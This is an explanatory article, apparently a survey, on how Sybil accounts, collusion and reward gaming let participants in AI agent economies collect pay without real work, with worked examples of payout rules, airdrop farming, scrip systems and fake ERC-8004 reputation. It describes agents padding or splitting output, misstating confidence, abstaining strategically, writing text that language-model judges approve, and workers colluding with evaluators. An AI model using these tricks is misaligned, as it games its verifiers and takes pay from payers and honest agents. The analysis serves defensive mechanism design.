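# Sybil, collusion and reward-gaming attacks on AI agent economies, and the defences against them

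## How an agent economy pays for verified contributions

In an agent economy, AI agents earn money, credits, computing time or reputation for work, and can spend or use what they earn. Most of the agents are large language models with software that lets them plan, act through tools and respond to the results. They submit contributions, such as answers, proofs, changes to a program or reviews of another agent's output. A verifier decides whether each contribution counts, and a formula called the payout rule converts the contributions that count into rewards. A person or organisation, called the principal, controls each agent account, and one principal may control many accounts.

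Participants in systems like this can try to collect pay without doing the work the payer wanted, in at least five ways. A principal can run Sybil identities, which are several accounts that pose as independent parties. Separate parties can collude to raise their joint reward above what their work earns. An agent can pad or split its output so that it counts as more work (verbosity inflation), misstate how sure it is (confidence manipulation), or skip tasks and hold back effort where that pays better than trying (strategic abstention). How well these attacks succeed depends on how the economy checks work and divides the money.

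### A proposal and a working system

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. Someone may build such an economy on purpose, for instance to run safe experiments, or it may emerge unplanned as many firms deploy agents. It is permeable to the extent that it and the human economy can affect each other. Unless something changes, they expect an unplanned and highly permeable economy. Permeability makes fraud more serious because exploitation can then take real money from people rather than just spoil an experiment.

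Tomašev and colleagues describe payment as passing back along a chain of agents. One agent answers a user with help from a second, which relied on a third, which relied on a fourth. The user sees only the agent that answered, so the economy has to trace credit back to the others. Tomašev and colleagues say it must do this in fine detail but give no formula for it.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for paying agents in a small economy. All the agents run on the same language model with different prompts, and each has a fixed bid and a balance of wealth. At each step of a task, each agent's prompt determines whether it is eligible to act, and the eligible agent with the highest bid acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it, or to the house if it is the first to act, and keeps any reward the task pays at that step. Suppose three agents with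 bids of 2, 3 and 4 credits act in turn and the finished task pays 10. The first agent pays 2 and receives 3, the second pays 3 and receives 4, and the third pays 4 and receives 10, so they gain 1, 1 and 6 credits. The first two gain credits without receiving the task reward because each leaves the task in a state that the next agent will pay for.

Between tasks, agents pay rent and the system deletes any agent whose wealth has gone negative. New agents also enter between tasks, with prompts that are either variations of a rich agent's prompt or repaired versions of a bankrupt agent's. A newcomer bids just above the highest rival bid at its first auction, so it always gets one trial. In the example, a newcomer able to do the closing agent's job would bid slightly over 4, and the middle agent would keep the difference. Qi and colleagues prove that surviving bids approach the action's value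 if payoffs are stable and good newcomers keep arriving.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, a population of agents limited to short outputs went from 15.9% to 57.0% correct, against 51.9% for one unrestricted agent on the same model. But the 57.0% comes from the best run, and the mean that Qi and colleagues report for the same configuration is 43.9%, below the single agent. On questions about company filings, the score rose from 45% to 60%, or three more correct answers on a test set of 20 questions. Removing the auction lowered mean accuracy on these questions by 4.5 points, and preventing repaired agents from entering lowered it by 26.5, so turnover seems to contribute more to accuracy than bidding does.

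None of this tests the economy against fraud, because the experimenters owned every agent and the agents could not choose their bids. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) would class this setup as "singular governance", where one organisation has authority over every agent. Their report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguishes this from federated governance, where several organisations share a set of rules, and from open environments with no central authority. Payment fraud becomes a serious problem in those two settings, because nobody can simply switch off a cheating agent.

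### From submission to payment

Agents that don't know each other can use wallets, smart contracts and escrow to make payments. A wallet is an account for digital money, controlled by whoever holds its cryptographic key, which can be an agent. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that moves money when the conditions in its code are met. In escrow, the payer gives the money in advance to a neutral holder, often a smart contract, which releases it once the work has passed verification.

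*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines the stages of a single job. A job is open until the client locks the budget in escrow, which makes it funded. The agent doing the work then submits it. Only the evaluator can mark the submitted job complete, which triggers payment. If the job is rejected or times out, the client gets the money back. The evaluator can also attach a reason to its verdict, and a reputation system such as the ERC-8004 registries can use that reason, so one verdict may earn an agent both money and a better reputation.

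### Kinds of verification

The standard does not specify what the evaluator does before it signs. A method is roughly stronger the less its verdict depends on anyone's opinion or interest.

Tests and formal proofs are the strongest way to verify a contribution, because a program checks the result and anyone can run the check again. Reid and colleagues attribute agents' success at software engineering to this kind of checking, since programs can verify the outputs and errors surface quickly. However, a test covers only the cases written into it, and a proof establishes only the statement somebody wrote down, so either may miss part of what the payer wanted.

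The next method is re-execution, in which the verifier runs the agent's computation again and compares the results. This catches invented output, but it cannot show that the computation was worth running, and it can take as much computation as the original work. A cryptographic proof can sometimes replace the second run. In *DAO-Agent* (2025), a design for paying teams of agents, a prover does the heavy calculation off the blockchain and posts a short proof, which the chain checks at a fixed cost however many agents took part. If verification fails, the payout is zero.

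Much work can't be checked by running a test or re-running it. Reid and colleagues mention law, where checking takes a qualified practitioner. A language model often judges such work. One evaluator operator in the forum thread on *ERC-8183* described giving a deliverable to three different models. Two confirmed it and one found the evidence insufficient. The resulting score of 0.667 was below the operator's threshold, so the evaluator rejected the job. Because these judges respond to text, an agent can learn to write text that they are likely to approve.

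Peers are the weakest verifiers, at least when they compete for the same rewards. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network that pools answers from many models and has the participants rank one another's responses. Its threat model includes an attacker who creates several identities, answers with cheap models or noise, and ranks its own identities high and honest participants low.

The ranking is not strict, since careful peers could judge work better than a sloppy test suite. An economy can also combine several checks. Tomašev and colleagues, for example, propose automated overseers for all activity, automated adjudication for the activity these overseers flag, and human experts for the hardest cases.

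### Three ways to divide the pool

After the verifier accepts contributions, the payout rule sets how much each account receives. Suppose $n$ accounts share a pool of $P$ credits. An equal share gives every account $P/n$. A proportional share gives account $i$ the amount $P \cdot w_i / \sum_j w_j$, where $w_i$ is its quantity of accepted work, such as the number of accepted items.

The remaining basis is marginal contribution, the value of the joint result with an agent's contribution minus its value without it. Write $v(S)$ for the value that a group $S$ of agents produces and $N$ for the full group. The leave-one-out payment is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$: remove one agent, keep the others and see how much value disappears. The Shapley value averages the agent's marginal contribution over all orders in which the agents could have joined:

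$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the group $S$ joined before agent $i$. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to teams of language-model agents and list its attractive properties. Agents with equal effect receive equal credit, an agent with no effect receives none, and the credits add up to the total value. An agent that makes the result worse receives negative credit.

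Leave-one-out is simpler but has no such tidy total, as two agents and a result worth 60 credits show:

| Situation | A alone | B alone | Both | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each solves the problem independently | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0, 0 | 30, 30 |
| Each supplies a half that is useless alone | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60, 60 | 30, 30 |
| B can only copy A | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60, 0 | 60, 0 |

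Leave-one-out pays nothing for a result that two agents found independently, and pays 120 credits in total for a result worth 60 when both agents were essential. Yang and colleagues say that duplicating another agent's work earns near-zero marginal credit under the Shapley rule. This is true of an agent that can only copy, but one that can produce the same result by itself collects half the credit, which anyone with spare accounts can exploit.

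Marginal contribution is also hard to measure. For ten agents, the exact Shapley value requires evaluating $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ groups of agents, while leave-one-out requires evaluating eleven. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves by example that a payer cannot work out marginal contributions from the team's results alone, without counterfactuals. Two agents, A and B, each output 0 or 1 at random, and the reward equals whichever output the system uses. One system always uses A's output and another always uses B's. The rewards have the same distribution in both systems, even though A fully determines the reward in the first and has no effect on it in the second.

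The value "without agent $i$" can be calculated in two ways, because another agent might have picked up the task. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes a leave-one-out reward on the actual allocation from a calculation that reassigns the work after removing the agent. If an agent added 10 credits of value and another idle agent would have added 8, the first method gives 10 and the second gives 2.

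Qi and colleagues' auction avoids these calculations. They show that if each bid correctly prices the rest of the job, an agent's payment matches its marginal contribution, up to a baseline. They call this "Shapley-like", but it covers only the order in which the agents acted and does not average over other orders.

### What an attacker can gain

Suppose each round has a pool of 100 credits. Ten agents with ten different principals each submit one contribution, and the verifier accepts all ten. Equal and proportional shares both pay each agent 10 credits. Leave-one-out and Shapley payments are also 10 credits each if the contributions are independent and equally valuable, so the choice of rule makes no difference in an honest round like this.

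Participants can cheat a payout rule by exploiting the count of participants, the verifier or the measure of work. Sybil identities inflate the count. If ten accounts share 100 credits equally, each receives 10. A principal that holds one of them and opens an eleventh account, with no work behind it, receives two payments of 9.09 credits instead.

A worker and a checker can collude to defeat verification by agreeing to split the payment, after which the checker can pass anything. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* thread relayed a variant, strictly a Sybil attack on the verifier, in which one actor uses two addresses to be both worker and evaluator. The job completes, the escrow pays out and the audit trail looks normal, but the client receives nothing.

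An agent can game the measure of its work through verbosity, confidence or abstention. It can split one contribution into two when pay depends on the number of items, overstate its certainty when stated confidence affects pay, or decline hard tasks when only accuracy on attempted tasks counts.

These attacks resemble reward hacking, in which a model under training learns behaviour that scores well without doing the task. But a training reward changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while a reward in an agent economy changes a balance. Yang and colleagues want their Shapley credits to be used as training rewards. In an agent economy, the cheat may be a person who plans the attack and uses an unmodified model. The distinction is less clear in the system built by Qi and colleagues, which keeps the weights frozen but breeds new prompts from wealthy agents, so a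 trick that earned wealth could spread through the population without any training.

An attack is profitable when its extra reward, compared with honest play, exceeds its extra cost. The cost includes accounts, fees, bribes and expected penalties, less any work that the attacker saves. The eleventh account above brings in 8.18 extra credits, so it pays if opening and running it costs less than that. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025), a design for rewarding many parties who jointly train one model, writes the condition for $n$ fake identities as

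$$R_{\text{sybil}} - n\,(S_{\min} + C_{\text{attestation}}) > R_{\text{honest}}$$

where $S_{\min}$ is the deposit per identity and $C_{\text{attestation}}$ the cost of certifying it. The formula treats the deposit as money spent, which seems too strict, since an attacker who escapes detection may get it back.

Whether an attack is profitable depends on the combined rewards of the whole group behind it. Qi and colleagues apply this to cartels in their economy, where payments between members cancel out, so bankruptcy is sure to remove a cartel only if every group of members that might survive loses money to outsiders. *Prrr* (2025), a scheme for rewarding parties who report data to a blockchain, uses the group total to cover both collusion and Sybil attacks in one proof. If independent reporters cannot raise their combined revenue by colluding, then one reporter posing as several cannot either.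 This holds because the scheme pays honest reporters according to the number of reports. It fails when every account gets an equal share, because one participant can then gain a lot by opening ten accounts, even though ten real participants would gain nothing by coordinating.

A defender can cap what an attack gains without identifying the attacker. This approach, called containment, is an alternative to detecting and removing every attacker, which looks difficult when *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) flags between 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers as Sybils on the three blockchains it examined. *AgentValve* (2026), a protocol for authorising payments in open agent markets, derives its cap from a network in which each participant extends a finite amount of trust to others. New accounts that trust only each other do not raise the cap. If honest participants have extended 15 credits of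 trust to a group of fake accounts, the group can draw at most 15 credits, however many accounts it contains. Those 15 credits may still be lost, and the attack is still profitable if winning the trust cost less than that.

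## When splitting into many Sybil identities pays

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur described an attack in which one party forges many identities to gain outsized influence over a network. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Douceur was considering networks that guard against bad machines by storing a file on several computers or sending the same query to several computers. These precautions fail if one party owns all of those computers.

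He argued that nobody can rule out the attack without a trusted authority that certifies identities. A computer on a network receives only messages, so it can check that two accounts are separate only by requiring something that one party would struggle to supply twice, such as answers to two hard puzzles at the same moment. A party with five times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass this test as five participants. If the tests happen at different times, one machine can complete them one after another and pass as any number of participants. Vouching has a similar flaw, because fake accounts that have already been accepted can vouch for new ones.

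A payer learns even less from puzzles when the solvers are AI agents. Two copies of a model are separate running programs, and each can honestly solve its own puzzle. The payer needs to know whether the copies have the same principal, and the puzzles don't show that.

A payer that cannot prevent extra accounts can still try to make them worthless. Game theorists call a set of rules false-name-proof, or Sybil-proof, if no participant does better with several identities than with one. Whether rules meet this standard can depend on what an identity costs. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, point out that different fields have assumed different costs without saying so. Ordinary mechanism design in effect treats extra identities as infinitely expensive. Research on Sybil attacks usually assumes that one attacker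 has cheap identities and everyone else is honest, while research on false names mostly sets the cost to zero for everyone. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna treat the cost per identity as a variable, $c$, and also calculate how much value an economy loses by tolerating extra identities or by using rules designed to discourage them.

### Equal shares of a fixed pool

In the earlier example, ten agents with one accepted contribution each share a pool of 100 credits. One agent opens four more accounts and submits a reworded copy of its contribution from each. If the verifier accepts the copies, fourteen accounts share the pool at 7.14 credits each, and the agent collects 35.7 credits instead of 10. The extra 25.7 credits come from the other nine agents. The payer still spends 100 credits and may not notice anything.

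Each extra account adds less than the one before it. The second account brings in 8.18 credits, the third 6.82, the fourth 5.77 and the fifth 4.95, while a sixth would add 4.29. Five accounts is therefore the best number if an account costs between 4.29 and 4.95 credits. In general, a principal with $x$ accounts, facing $y$ accounts that belong to others, earns

$$U(x,y) = \frac{x}{x+y}R - cx$$

from a pool of $R$. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna give an example with a pool of 10, three other accounts and a cost of 0.1 per account. One account earns 2.4 and two earn 3.8. By the same formula, the principal should go on to fourteen accounts, which earn about 6.8.

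If all $n$ principals respond to the same incentive, rather than only one agent cheating, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that in equilibrium each opens about $R(n-1)/(cn^2)$ accounts. With ten principals, a pool of 100 credits and a cost of 1 credit per account, each opens nine accounts. Each still receives a tenth of the pool, but has spent 9 of its 10 credits on accounts. Cutting the cost to 0.1 credits doesn't help, because each principal then opens ninety accounts and again spends 9 credits. Either way, the group keeps about 10 of the 100 credits. The other 90 are lost if the principals spent them on computation, but not if they paid them as fees that the operator can return.

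An equal-share rule can be made Sybil-proof even when accounts are free, but only by paying out less in total as more accounts join. A principal that opens a second account must not collect more from two accounts than it did from one, so the payment per account has to fall by at least half with each new account. The largest payment that satisfies this condition is $R/2^{n-1}$ for each of $n$ accounts. If $R$ is 100 credits, two accounts receive 50 each, three receive 25 each and four receive 12.5 each. Ten accounts receive about 0.2 each, less than 2 credits in total. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna call this technique "pie shrinking with crowding" and prove that no other Sybil-proof rule based only on the number of accounts pays out more. A rule that withholds 98% of the money from ten honest agents is hardly usable, seemingly because the number of accounts is little evidence of what anyone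 contributed.

### Fixed rewards and shared pools in airdrops

Blockchain companies pay per account in airdrops, which give tokens to accounts that meet some condition, such as having traded on the platform. People who create accounts just to collect the tokens are known as airdrop farmers. *Platform Building with Fake Users* (Halaburda, Livshits and Yaish, 2024) cites an estimate that nearly half of the addresses in an airdrop by Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, shared an owner with another address. The paper also mentions a participant in the referral scheme of DoorDash, a food delivery company, who made \$194,800 with 487 accounts, or \$400 per account.

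A platform can promise every eligible account a fixed reward or divide a fixed pool among them. *Platform Building With Fake Consumers*, a 2026 talk by the same three researchers, compares these designs in a market where fake accounts cost nothing. It calls the second design a "proportional airdrop", but each account gets an equal share, as in the equal shares above, rather than pay in proportion to work. Fixed rewards can seriously damage the platform's revenue. With a shared pool, farmers limit how many accounts they create because each new one dilutes the rewards of those they already have.

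In the fuller model in *Platform Building with Fake Users*, each farmed claim costs $c_F$ and farmers can enter freely. If the fixed reward is below $c_F$, no farmer enters. If it is above $c_F$, every additional claim is profitable and entry has no limit. At exactly $c_F$, farmers are indifferent and any number of claims is possible. If claims instead share a pool of size $\Omega$, farmers enter until each claim pays just what it costs them, which happens at $\Omega/c_F$ claims. For example, if a claim costs a farmer 2 credits, a fixed reward of 3 credits attracts unlimited claims, while a pool of 100 credits attracts 50 claims that pay 2 credits each. The pool caps the platform's losses but does not direct the money to honest users. If a claim costs honest users 4 credits, none of them will claim, and farmers will take all 100.

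Halaburda and colleagues argue that this outcome can be good for the platform and its users. If the rewarded task improves the platform for everyone, as supplying money for others to trade against does, the platform is buying a useful input from the cheapest supplier. In one of their numerical examples, the task costs farmers 0.20 and ordinary users 0.80. If the platform screens out every farmer, rewarding the task is too expensive, and the platform attracts 60% of potential users. If it lets farmers in, it buys enough of the input to attract every potential user. The farmers make no profit, because competition drives the reward down to their cost.

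The argument holds only if the task is useful whoever does it and farmers are the cheapest suppliers. Halaburda and colleagues say that screening is still the natural response when either condition fails. They also consider users who can make their first claim more cheaply than a farmer but would find a second one expensive. In that case, a small pool attracts only real users, and a larger one brings in farmers.

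The important assumption for an agent economy is that each claim delivers a unit of real activity. A payer that wants 10,000 labelled images may not care if one principal supplied them from a hundred accounts. But five versions of one answer are worth no more than one, so the extra accounts in the 100-credit example leave the honest agents worse off without benefiting the payer.

### Copies under marginal-contribution payments

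Paying agents for their marginal contribution should remove the gain from copying, because a copy adds no value. The Shapley value does this in the running example, where ten agents have made ten different contributions worth 10 credits each. If one agent resubmits its contribution from four more accounts, its five accounts share the 10 credits that the contribution is worth, and the other agents lose nothing.

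The result changes when two agents hold the same finding. If agents A and B independently discover a finding worth 100 credits, each receives 50. Suppose A then resubmits the finding under a second name. Only the account that comes first in an ordering adds value, and the three accounts are equally likely to come first, so each receives 33.3 credits. A's two accounts collect 66.7 in total, while B drops to 33.3. With $k$ accounts against B's one, A gets $100k/(k+1)$, the same as it would get from a 100-credit pool split equally among accounts.

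Leave-one-out pays nothing for a finding that two agents share, so A has no reason to add a copy. But B has no reason to do the work if it expects A to find the same thing. The rule also makes sabotage easy. If B is the only discoverer and A submits a reworded copy that the payer takes for an independent finding, B's payment falls from 100 to zero. A earns nothing directly, but it may benefit if B stops competing.

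The table gives agent A's total payment before and after it resubmits its work.

| Payout rule | Ten different contributions, A resubmits its own from four extra accounts | A and B hold the same finding worth 100, A resubmits it once |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share per account | 10 → 35.7 | 50 → 66.7 |
| Proportional, copies counted as work | 10 → 35.7 | 50 → 66.7 |
| Proportional, only the earliest version counted | 10 → 10 | No change |
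| Shapley value | 10 → 10 | 50 → 66.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Data markets have the same problem, because a seller can copy a dataset for nothing. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) multiplies each seller's Shapley payment by a factor that shrinks exponentially as its data become more similar to everybody else's. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) proposed another replication-robust payment, for parties that pool their training data. Suppose the similarity discount halves a payment for each identical submission from another account. A and B then receive 25 credits each for their shared finding. If A resubmits it, each of the three accounts receives 8.3, so copying reduces A's total from 25 to 16.7.

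The drawback is that the payer withholds half the value of the finding even when both agents are honest. Some loss is unavoidable if the payer cannot tell who owns which account. A rule that treats identical submissions alike and always pays out the full 100 credits has to pay 50 each for two and 33.3 each for three, which makes copying profitable. The halving rule from the equal-share case withholds less than the similarity discount here. It pays A and B the full 50 each. If A adds a copy, each of the three accounts gets 25, so A gains nothing, but B still loses 25 credits. And if ten honest agents reach the same answer, which seems likely when they run on the same language model, they share less than 2 credits between them.

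An agent can also use extra accounts to divide its work instead of copying it. When A and B each supply an indispensable half of a result worth 60 credits, the Shapley value pays them 30 each. If A divides its half between two accounts and the result needs both pieces, all three accounts are indispensable and receive 20 credits each, so A collects 40. A gains even more from splitting under leave-one-out, where its income doubles from 60 credits to 120.

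The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction has a similar payment rule and a similar weakness. Each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. If a company bids 100 credits for a pair of processors, an attacker who values the pair at only 80 can enter under two names, each bidding 100 for one processor. Both names win and pay nothing, because if either were removed, the best outcome for the remaining bidders would still be worth 100, which the other name already gets. The attacker gets both processors for free, even though the company values them more. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna credit Yokoo and colleagues with proving that VCG is not false-name-proof, and that no auction for bundles of goods can be false-name-proof and also always give the goods to those who value them most.

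### Why the proportional rule stands out

Proportional payment avoids most of these problems if someone can measure work properly. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) proves that proportional payment is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. The paper studies Bitcoin, where computers called miners guess repeatedly at the answer to a puzzle and the first to solve it wins a reward. A miner's expected reward is proportional to the number of guesses it makes.

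Write $h = (h_1, \ldots, h_n)$ for the amounts of work that $n$ accounts contribute, in whole units, and $x_i(h) \geq 0$ for account $i$'s expected share of a reward of 1. The theorem uses four axioms:

- **Symmetry.** Only work matters, and names do not: $x(\pi(h)) = \pi(x(h))$ for every reordering $\pi$ of the accounts.
- **Strong budget balance.** The rule pays out the whole reward: $\sum_i x_i(h) = 1$ for every $h$.
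- **Sybil-proofness.** If account $i$ splits into a set $S$ of accounts, giving a new list $h'$ with $\sum_{j \in S} h'_j \leq h_i$, then $\sum_{j \in S} x_j(h') \leq x_i(h)$.
- **Weak collusion-proofness.** If a set $T$ of accounts merges into one account $i^*$ with $h'_{i^*} \leq \sum_{j \in T} h_j$ and divides the proceeds in proportion to work, at least one member $i$ gains nothing: $x_{i^*}(h') \cdot h_i / \sum_{j \in T} h_j \leq x_i(h)$.

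If participants care only about their expected reward, the one rule that satisfies all four is $x_i(h) = h_i / \sum_j h_j$.

The proof rules out any payment above or below a miner's proportional share. Suppose one miner contributes 3 units of work and seven others contribute 1 unit each, for a total of 10. If the large miner split into three equal accounts, there would be ten identical accounts, and symmetry and budget balance would give each of them 0.1 of the reward. The large miner would then receive 0.3 in total, so it would have a reason to split if the rule paid it less than 0.3 as one account. If the rule paid it more, say 0.36, three of the ten single-unit accounts would have a reason to merge and take 0.12 each instead of 0.1. The rule must therefore pay it exactly 0.3. Chen and colleagues extend this argument by induction to any list of miners.

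Dropping an axiom allows other rules. Payment in proportion to the square of work is Sybil-proof but rewards mergers. Payment in proportion to the square root of work deters mergers but rewards splitting. Under the square-root rule, two miners with 4 units each get half the reward each, but one that splits into four single-unit accounts gets two thirds. An operator might choose this rule to limit how much the largest contributors take, but it would reward those contributors for splitting up. Chen and colleagues show that if the rule may withhold part of the reward, it can also scale every proportional share by the same factor, as long as this factor never falls when total work rises.

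Risk aversion also affects which reward rules can resist Sybil attacks and collusion. Bitcoin gives the whole reward to one winner, so a small miner could wait years to win. Chen and colleagues prove that when participants dislike risk, the only lottery rule that satisfies symmetry, a weak form of budget balance, Sybil-proofness and weak collusion-proofness is one that never pays. Risk-averse participants will want to form pools and share their winnings. Dividing each reward among all contributors removes the problem, which gives an agent economy a reason to divide rewards instead of drawing lots.

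The theorem relies on the condition $\sum_{j \in S} h'_j \leq h_i$ in the definition of Sybil-proofness, which says that splitting cannot create work. This holds in Bitcoin, where opening a second account produces no extra guesses. In an agent economy, the amount of work is whatever the verifier accepts. If an agent passes off one contribution as five, its measured work rises from 1 unit to 5, the condition fails, and the proportional rule pays 35.7 credits, the same as equal shares did. The payment falls to 25 credits if the verifier rejects two of the four copies, to 18.2 if it rejects three, and to 10 if it rejects all of them. A proportional rule therefore protects the pool only to the extent that the verifier can recognise reworded copies.

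Even with perfect verification, the theorem has a further gap. It compares payments while holding everybody else's work fixed, but other agents may change how much they do. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that proportional rules can stop being Sybil-proof when a principal can commit its extra accounts to act independently, for example through a smart contract. In one of their games, $n$ agents compete for a reward $R$, each unit of work costs 1, and each agent earns $R/n^2$ after costs. With ten agents and a reward of 100 credits, each earns 1 credit. If one principal commits to running two agents, each pursuing only its own profit, there are eleven agents and each earns 0.83 credits, so the principal makes 1.65. Its two agents together do 16.5 units of work, up from 9 with one agent, and each rival does slightly less than before. It is debatable whether this counts as an attack, since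 nobody has submitted a copy or deceived a verifier.

### Extra accounts in a scrip economy

Extra accounts can also help an agent win jobs, which benefits the agent even if every credit buys real work. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2009) study this in *Manipulating Scrip Systems*, using an economy that runs on scrip, an artificial currency that participants earn by serving one another. In each round, one agent offers one unit of scrip for a job. Agents able to do the job can volunteer, and one volunteer is chosen at random. Because work takes effort, an agent volunteers only while it holds fewer than $k$ units. Volunteering with an extra account raises an agent's chance of being chosen.

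An agent that runs out of scrip cannot buy services, so the benefit of a Sybil is that it spends less time with nothing. Let $r$ be the agent's chance of earning a unit in a round when it volunteers, divided by its chance of needing to spend one. Kash and colleagues prove that in the long run it can pay for a fraction

$$\frac{r - r^{k+1}}{1 - r^{k+1}}$$

of the requests that someone is willing to serve, or $k/(k+1)$ when $r = 1$. Take an agent with $k = 5$ that earns half as easily as it spends, so $r = 0.5$. It can pay for 49% of its requests. If each extra account adds the same chance of earning as the first, a second account raises this to 83%, a third to 95% and a fourth to 98%. The first Sybil is worth a great deal and the third hardly anything, so Kash and colleagues think that a modest cost per account would deter most users.

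This conclusion holds only while few agents have Sybils. As more agents open extra accounts, those with a single account win fewer draws and run out of scrip more often, which gives them a stronger reason to open extra accounts too. Kash and colleagues therefore advise operators to discourage Sybils early. Giving every new account some starting scrip makes the problem worse, because each Sybil then earns its owner free scrip.

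The effect on the whole economy depends on how much scrip is in circulation. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) illustrates this with a babysitting cooperative in Washington whose members paid each other in coupons. When there were too few coupons, couples stayed at home to save them. After the cooperative issued too many, most couples felt rich and nobody wanted to babysit. In the paper's model, more scrip per agent makes everyone better off up to a critical point, beyond which no agent is willing to work and the economy crashes.

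Sybils lower the average holding at which the economy crashes. An agent with extra accounts can earn quickly whenever it needs to, so it keeps a smaller reserve and stops volunteering sooner. In an example from the 2009 paper, the economy without Sybils crashes when the average holding reaches somewhere between 10.25 and 10.5 units per agent. If a fifth of the agents open one extra account each, it crashes at 9.5, a level that was close to ideal without Sybils. These numbers are calculated equilibria for an economy of simple, nearly identical agents with fixed prices, so they are a poor guide to where a real economy would fail. But the example shows that an operator who tunes an economy to run as well as possible with honest agents may leave it with very little margin against a crash.

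Sybils sometimes make the economy work better. Agents with many accounts rarely run out of scrip, so they place more orders, and others can earn by filling them. In one of the 2009 examples, total welfare rises once the agents with Sybils have at least two each, although agents without Sybils are worse off until the others have eight each. Kash and colleagues do not recommend relying on this. They prove that when all agents are otherwise alike, the operator can do at least as well without Sybils by adjusting the supply of scrip.

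To make that adjustment, the operator needs to know how many agents there are and how the scrip is spread among them, and extra accounts obscure both. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting a balance can even make an economy look less equal. If two agents hold 10 credits each, the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is 0. If one of them moves a credit to a second account, the operator sees balances of 10, 9 and 1 and calculates a Gini coefficient of 0.3. Yaish and colleagues prove that no Sybil-proof measure, meaning one that splitting cannot change, always falls when a richer account gives money to a poorer one. Sybil-proof measures can depend only on total wealth, so they give the same value whether one principal holds everything or all of them hold the same amount.

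## Fake reputation measured in live agent markets

ERC-8004 is a public standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains. Its first contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and by mid-May people had registered more than 170,000 agents on three chains. Accounts cost almost nothing, so one party can open many. But every registration and rating is public, so researchers can look for reviewers probably controlled by the same person or organization and estimate how much of the reputation is fake.

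The standard defines three registries, each a smart contract deployed once per chain. The identity registry gives an agent a number and a transferable token, which links to a file that describes the agent and lists its service endpoints, the addresses where clients can reach it. The reputation registry stores clients' ratings. Each rating consists of a number, up to two tags naming what the number measures and, optionally, a link to a file of evidence. The validation registry would store verdicts from independent checkers, who might re-run an agent's work or verify a cryptographic proof of it. Nobody was known to have deployed the validation registry on the main chains by mid-May, so clients had only the ratings to judge agents by.

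The rules for leaving a rating became looser before launch. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required clients to register and agents to authorise each client's feedback. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, let unregistered clients leave ratings but kept the authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. It also warned that Sybil attacks would still be possible. The live contracts have neither the authorisation nor the limit, and any account can rate an agent except the agent's registered owner or operator. Authorisation would have made it harder for strangers to post hostile ratings, although owners could still have approved their own fake clients.

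### Registered agents and working agents

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. They also collected the linked files, the transaction fees and payments to agents.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
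| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

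Most registrations are not for an agent that anyone could hire. The share with no link to a description file is 53% on Ethereum, 37% on Base and 9% on BSC. The paper's abstract describes the 3%, 4% and 15% as agents with a live endpoint, but the count covers endpoints that owners declared, so the share with a working endpoint may be lower. One stock description of a trading agent accounts for 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on BSC.

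Platforms register agents for their users, so bulk registration is not always a sign of Sybils. An account associated with Nookplot, one such platform, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no client feedback, real or fake, by 9 June, and that agents rarely rated one another. On Base, by contrast, more than half of all registered agents had a rating by mid-May.

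### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

An account must hold some of a chain's own currency to pay transaction fees, so a new reviewer usually needs somebody to send it money. Xiong and colleagues used these first payments to group the reviewers:

1. They found the account that first sent each reviewer the chain's currency, and set aside funders that were smart contracts.
2. They followed the funding back to its root. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C both belong to A's group.
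3. They joined groups across chains. If one address first funded a reviewer on Base and another on BSC, both reviewers belong to the same group.
4. They flagged the reviewers that shared a root with others.

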